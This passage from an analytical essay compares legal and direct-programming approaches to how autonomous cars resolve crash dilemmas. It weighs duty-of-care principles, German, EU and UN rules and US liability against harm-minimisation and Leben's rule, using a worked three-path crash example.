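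In a dilemma, the guard can lower the speed of the impact, but the model's steering still determines who is hit. Four of the guard's rules act only on the throttle and brake, and its steering rule only prevents turns too sharp for the speed. If the model has already begun to steer towards the cyclist, the guard slows the car but does not turn it back towards the pedestrian. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can block a dangerous command but cannot supply a safe path that the model has not generated.

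*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes SafetyNet, a safety layer that can alter a model's planned path if the path breaks traffic rules or is likely to end in a collision. Such a layer could apply a rulebook to several paths and enforce a legislature's ranking among those available to it, as far as the sensor data is accurate. This looks like the most promising way to make a learned model follow a crash rule, because the ranking stays in readable code that an authority can inspect.

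### Testing for approval

An authority that cannot read a rule in the software can still test what the car does, but counting miles on the road will not be enough. A car that averages one accident in a million hours has about a 37 percent chance of completing a million test hours without one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and that the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software. If dilemmas occur about once in a billion miles, an examiner would have to stage them in simulation.

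Staged tests can overstate how well a learned model drives. The benchmark that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used presents each hazard twice on the same road, once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones. The unguarded model completed 93.3 percent of the familiar routes without a failure but only 70.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If an authority published its test scenes in advance, it would probably measure how well companies had prepared for them.

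An examiner could use paired scenes to test whether a car complies with the German and European bans on using personal characteristics. The examiner would run the same crash twice, once with an elderly pedestrian and once with a young adult of similar build who moves in the same way, and check whether the car's path changes. If it never changed in 3,000 varied and independent pairs, the examiner could be about 95 percent confident that it would change in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. A manufacturer could include this result in its safety case, but it would not prove that the model ignores age, and it would be weak evidence about situations unlike those tested.

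The same examiner could put two people on one path and one on the other and measure precisely how often the car spares the two, but no law in force specifies which result counts as passing.

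## How does the legal route compare with direct programming?

In the example crash, a car can brake and probably hit a pedestrian (path A), swerve into the oncoming lane and endanger its passenger and another driver (path B), or steer into a wall and endanger only its passenger (path C). With direct programming, each moral rule gives a definite answer. The car takes path A under occupant priority, path B under Leben's rule of protecting the worst-off, and path C under harm minimisation. The legal answers are less definite. The table assumes that the pedestrian stepped out without warning.

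| | A: brake in lane | B: swerve into the oncoming lane | C: steer into the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-of-care principles | Required | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| German act and decree | Allowed, unless the aim is to favour the passenger | Not expressly forbidden | Allowed |
| EU regulation | Hard to defend | Allowed on one reading | Allowed on another reading |
| UN regulations, read literally | Favoured | Disfavoured | Disfavoured |
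| American product liability | Open to attack | Hardest to defend | Easiest to defend |

No path is safe under all five. The duty-of-care principles and product liability lead to different paths, although both rest on current American law. The principles come from drivers' duties, while a product liability jury compares the car's design with safer alternatives. A company has to account for both, so existing law does not settle the dilemma as neatly as D'Amato and colleagues suggest.

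### Does the duty of care choose between braking and the wall?

The principles exclude path B because it would bring the oncoming driver too close to the car. Between A and C, their wording favours braking, since one version of the rule covers objects, such as a wall, as well as people. Even a last-resort path must end in a safe state, and a crash with a 40 percent chance of killing the passenger can hardly be called safe. Gerdes does take passengers into account. He told Stanford HAI that dilemmas arise when a car cannot meet its obligations to "all road users and its passengers". He also called it unpalatable for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people.

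The moral case for A over C is weaker than the textual one. The oncoming driver is not involved in the conflict, whereas the passenger is riding in the car that is about to hit someone. Goodall discusses such choices as part of the duty to act, and asks whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. American law seldom requires people to risk their lives for strangers, but this is a weak argument for braking here because the car itself is endangering the pedestrian.

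### What do the German, EU and UN texts leave open?

A company that chooses path A to spare its passenger violates the German decree. The act also requires the car to avoid and reduce harm, but does not specify whether the planner should compare total harm or the highest individual risk, or whether it should use probabilities at all. Three manufacturers could therefore all claim to comply even if their cars took different paths, with one braking in every emergency, another protecting the worst-off person, and a third minimising total harm.

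Path A is harder to justify under the EU regulation, which requires the car to minimise risks. Steering into the wall carries less risk than braking, measured by either the total or the highest individual risk (0.40 against 0.50 in both cases). The clause on vulnerable road users also counts against hitting the pedestrian. A manufacturer could still argue that swerves go wrong so often that a policy of always braking minimises risk overall, but it would need evidence. The regulation does not settle the choice between B and C.

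The UN texts leave open whether a collision that someone else caused counts against the car. If it doesn't, braking is the manufacturer's safest choice.

### Suppose the pedestrian was crossing lawfully

Suppose instead that the pedestrian had a green light and the car should have stopped, but its brakes were weaker than the software assumed. The verdict under the UN rules changes most, because the car's own driving would now cause the collision on every path. The clause against causing collisions therefore no longer favours A, and only the vague duty to reduce severity remains.

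The duty-of-care verdict stays the same, but Gerdes's reason for it no longer applies because the pedestrian did not create the conflict. The EU regulation still counts against braking. A lawful crossing is also easy to foresee, so the manufacturer may have broken its duty to avoid foreseeable collisions before the dilemma began.

In Germany, an uncertainty disappears if the pedestrian has a green light. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act bans weighing people by personal characteristics but doesn't define that term. It is therefore unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. If obeying the law is not a personal characteristic, a company could program its car to give less weight to the jaywalker's risk and brake. It could not give less weight to a pedestrian's risk on that basis if the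 pedestrian had a green light.

Civil damages can reverse the choice. Suppose a company pays $3 million for each death, reduced by the victim's share of the fault. If the pedestrian is 80 percent to blame, braking costs the company an average of 0.50 × 0.20 × $3 million, or $0.3 million, and hitting the wall costs 0.40 × $3 million, or $1.2 million. If the pedestrian is blameless, braking costs $1.5 million and the wall still costs $1.2 million. A car that minimised liability would hit the pedestrian if they were more than 20 percent to blame and hit the wall if they were less. That rule would follow from the way courts reduce damages, although no legislature has approved it for crash decisions.

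### Who had a say, and can others predict the car?

When a company chooses the weights, only its staff have a say, and when an owner turns a dial, only the owner does. A statute gives pedestrians more influence, because they can vote. But legal rules vary in how much influence they give the public. Germany's parliament debated its ban on personal characteristics, while a technical committee approved the European version. The speakers in the UN drafting reports that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces are governments, the European Commission and associations of car and motorcycle manufacturers. Legislators, judges and juries have shaped the American duty of care for over a century, but they had human drivers in mind.

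Other road users also need to be able to predict roughly what a car will do, and this depends more on what the rule is than on who sets it. A car that always brakes in its lane is easy to predict. A harm-minimising car may swerve or not depending on how solid a wall is or how many people are in another vehicle, which a pedestrian cannot know. A company could adopt the braking rule without any law, but a law can make all cars follow the same rule, so that a pedestrian doesn't have to recognise the make of a car to guess how it will react.

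Predictability also has a drawback. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, a 2013 essay for The Atlantic, Patrick Lin warns that drivers may exploit it by cutting in front of a car they are confident will slow down or swerve.

### Precision and inspection

Direct programming is much more precise than the legal route. A cost function returns an answer for every crash, including those its engineers did not anticipate. Legal texts mostly set standards, such as driving like a careful and competent human, and specialists have not agreed on what good driving is. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) find numerous principles and models but no framework that brings them together. Kirchmair concludes that lawmakers who want to regulate software have to "put numbers in the law".

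An explicit formula is also easier to inspect than a general duty, but only for someone who has the right to see it, and that right comes from law. Germany's licensing authority can demand the software and request data such as position and speed for accident research. The UN rules require cars to store safety data, according to UN News (2026). Full publication might be unwise, since Kriebitz and colleagues warn that hackers could use the same information. A rule about distances is easier to check than either a formula or a general duty, because an examiner can stage a crossing on a test track and measure the gap without reading any code.

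### Corrections and borders

A company can correct a bad weight with a software update, perhaps within days, while legislation takes years. Canada's representative said in January 2026 that work towards the UN rules had begun a decade earlier. The last step can be quick. The EU's parking amendment entered into force on 24 March 2026, three weeks after its adoption, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). But the regulation it amended was by then more than three years old.

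A software update can remove a bias in days, but it could introduce one just as quickly, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing. A change in the law, by contrast, is public and applies to every manufacturer's cars.

The law can change when a car crosses a border, even if the company's formula stays the same. D'Amato and colleagues note that even within the United States, an appeal court's ruling on traffic law holds only in its own state. Arizona requires driverless cars to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, but Kirchmair found no rule on moral dilemmas in Arizona, any other state or federal law. The conflict between the United States and the EU is sharper. A car that brakes and hits the pedestrian follows the duty-of-care principles but may be hard to get approved in the EU, so a manufacturer selling in both markets might need two crash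 rules.

Mutual recognition under the UN rules will make it easier to sell cars abroad but will not spread expertise in the same way. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approval. The British representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one.

### Why disagreement favours a shared rule

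Since direct programming is more precise and quicker to correct, the case for law depends largely on who has the right to choose. Himmelreich makes this case in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), arguing that how cars behave is a collective decision. People therefore have to ask how to treat reasonable disagreement, how much control to leave to individuals, and who has legitimate authority to make the rule. In his view, society should not deduce the answer from one moral theory or expect social science to supply all of it.

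Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, develop the first of these concerns using Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which holds that reasonable people in a free society will always have incompatible moral outlooks. In the worked crash, a utilitarian chooses the wall, a follower of Leben chooses the oncoming lane, and someone who thinks a car must never draw in an outsider may choose to brake. All three can accept the same figures and reason correctly from them. Brändle and Schmidt suggest that if every car followed utilitarian rules, a Kantian might be unable to use one in good conscience and could end up excluded from the transport system.

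A majority vote would not solve this because, as the philosopher Geoff Keeling objects, a majority can choose something immoral. Brändle and Schmidt look for a middle way that starts from moral commitments all reasonable citizens already share, even if for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Citizens then adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Surveys can show what people judge, but they do not count as votes. Existing law is another source because it records principles that a society has already accepted.

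This account fits the German act rather well. Utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Leben can all agree that human life comes before property, and most would agree that a car should not choose victims by sex or status. Agreement on age is harder, since some utilitarians count the years of life a person has left. Parliament enacted these rules but did not include one on the number of victims, where the three groups disagree most.

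Brändle and Schmidt suggest regulating autonomous cars roughly like human drivers, but only as a stopgap for a society that agrees on too little to go further. D'Amato and colleagues propose something close to this as a full solution. Brändle and Schmidt would consider that a wasted opportunity, because a machine could follow better rules than any human can. The two teams also disagree about whether traffic law already contains a moral judgement about dilemmas. Brändle and Schmidt's view that it doesn't is more convincing, at least for choices between victims, because courts have mostly excused drivers for what they did in a panic, which is not the same as approving it as a policy.

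A society may also conclude that no rule is acceptable and refuse to license the cars. Brändle and Schmidt imagine citizens who agree that nobody may ever treat a person as an object, and who regard every automated choice between risks as a killing.

The argument has two weaknesses. Requiring rules to be acceptable to every reasonable citizen sets a very high standard, and whoever defines "reasonable" determines whose objections count. The argument also supports only rules that come from a fair public process. It gives little support to the EU's clauses, and none to a weight that a manufacturer chose because the statute did not specify one.

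### When obeying the law causes the crash

Lin's essay gives an example of how strict obedience to traffic law can cause a crash. A small branch sticks out over a highway, and no traffic is coming the other way. A human driver crosses the double yellow line to get around it. An automated car that strictly obeys the line comes to a full stop, and the drivers behind run into it.

Obeying the law might not even protect the manufacturer in court. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent, but D'Amato and colleagues report that an unexpected stop by the car in front can overturn that presumption.

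The duty-of-care principles only partly solve the problem. They let a car break an explicit rule when a collision is imminent, but a car that can stop in time for a branch in its lane faces no imminent collision. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, the car may treat the branch as one. Otherwise it has to wait. Asking the regulator to change the rule, as D'Amato and colleagues recommend, is a reasonable long-term policy, but it doesn't help the drivers waiting behind the car.

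Reed (2021) notes that departing from strict compliance may sometimes reduce harm, and that existing law allows this discretion through phrases such as "due care". Planning software requires numerical values, but if a legislature replaced all such phrases with numbers, more cars would follow the rules too rigidly, for example by stopping for a branch in the road.

The law may also have no rule for crash decisions. Lin repeats Smith's argument that automated cars were probably legal in the United States only because nobody had prohibited them. By the same logic, a company may put its passengers first wherever no crash rule exists, though it could be sued afterwards. Kirchmair doubts that manufacturers will voluntarily set rules of their own, since no answer to a dilemma helps sell cars.

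A law can also be outdated or wrong. Lin imagines a car that refuses to drive itself in daylight because a headlight is broken. The German law that allowed hijacked airliners to be shot down was a mistake, but it was public, so people could challenge it in court. By contrast, people might never discover a mistake in a company's cost function.

Lin wants legislators to think about ethics before they write the law, but he does not want cars to ignore the law. He criticizes blind obedience more than the legal route itself.

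### Does the legal route avoid moral choices?

D'Amato and colleagues say that under their principles, engineers are not "calculating the worth of one individual vs. another". This is true but incomplete. Gerdes himself observes, about responsibility-sensitive safety, that a car will behave in some way in a dilemma whether or not anyone designed that behaviour. The same applies to his own envelopes, because the developer sets the distances and decides what counts as reasonable behaviour by other people.

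Two professors make a similar point in a letter in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology). When other vehicles are speeding, the safest speed may be illegal, so the developer must decide whether safety or obeying the law comes first. They think either choice is defensible and want a public debate about what developers should have to disclose about the values programmed into their cars.

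Such choices also arise outside emergencies. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) is about ordinary driving in which people's interests conflict and no action is clearly best. Speed is an obvious case. Both 25 and 30 mph might count as reasonable beside a row of parked vans, but only the slower car stops in time for the pedestrian on the city street.

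Engineers still make moral choices under the legal route, but the kind of choice can change. An engineer who sets a safety margin applies it to everybody without knowing whom it will harm, whereas multiplying the passenger's risk by 1.5 means deciding that other people matter less. If the margin turns out to be wrong, an injured pedestrian has suffered from a bad safety decision, but nobody has ranked them below a customer. Ranking people this way is the worse choice, and companies cannot legally make it where the law bans occupant priority, as in Germany and the EU.

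### Prohibitions first, then a formula

Legislatures find it easier to agree on what a car must not do, while engineers need a formula that always returns an answer. Several proposals combine legal prohibitions with such a formula. D'Amato and colleagues explain that modern planners treat some requirements as hard constraints, which every path must satisfy, and others as quantities to minimise. In their design, legal duties are the constraints, and the planner optimises within them. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks work similarly if a parliament sets the highest-priority rules and companies set the rest. Himmelreich would also let passengers set some driving parameters, to respect their agency.

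Suppose a statute forbids cars from endangering uninvolved people or favouring their occupants. In the worked crash, this rules out path B. Under harm minimisation, the wall is then preferable to braking, because 0.40 is less than 0.50. Leben's rule, which had selected path B, now selects the wall too.

This agreement does not depend on the particular figures. When each remaining path endangers only one person, the total risk and the highest individual risk are the same number, so both rules lead to the same choice. A legislature could settle such cases without choosing between Rawls and the utilitarians. The rules can lead to different choices when a path endangers several people. If one path puts two people at a risk of 0.30 each and another puts one person at 0.40, a car following harm minimisation would take the second path, and a car following Leben's rule would take the first.

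An absolute ban on endangering uninvolved people would be too strict, because it would make a car hit a pedestrian rather than scrape a van. The statute could exclude a path only if it raises an uninvolved person's risk of death above a limit, such as 0.01. Path B, with a risk of 0.30, would still be forbidden, while a scrape with a risk of 0.001 would be allowed. The Munich planner already sorts paths by a maximum acceptable risk, so engineers know how to build this. Legislators would be making a moral choice when they set the limit, but they would make it in public.

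The statute would also have to cover crashes in which every path breaks a prohibition. A car that loses its brakes on a crowded street may have no permitted path left, and a planner with only hard constraints would then find no solution. D'Amato and colleagues list the order in which the car gives up its requirements, and Censi and colleagues rank the rules. If parliament enacted the prohibitions without such an order, the company would have to choose one, and would thereby decide what the car does in the worst crashes.
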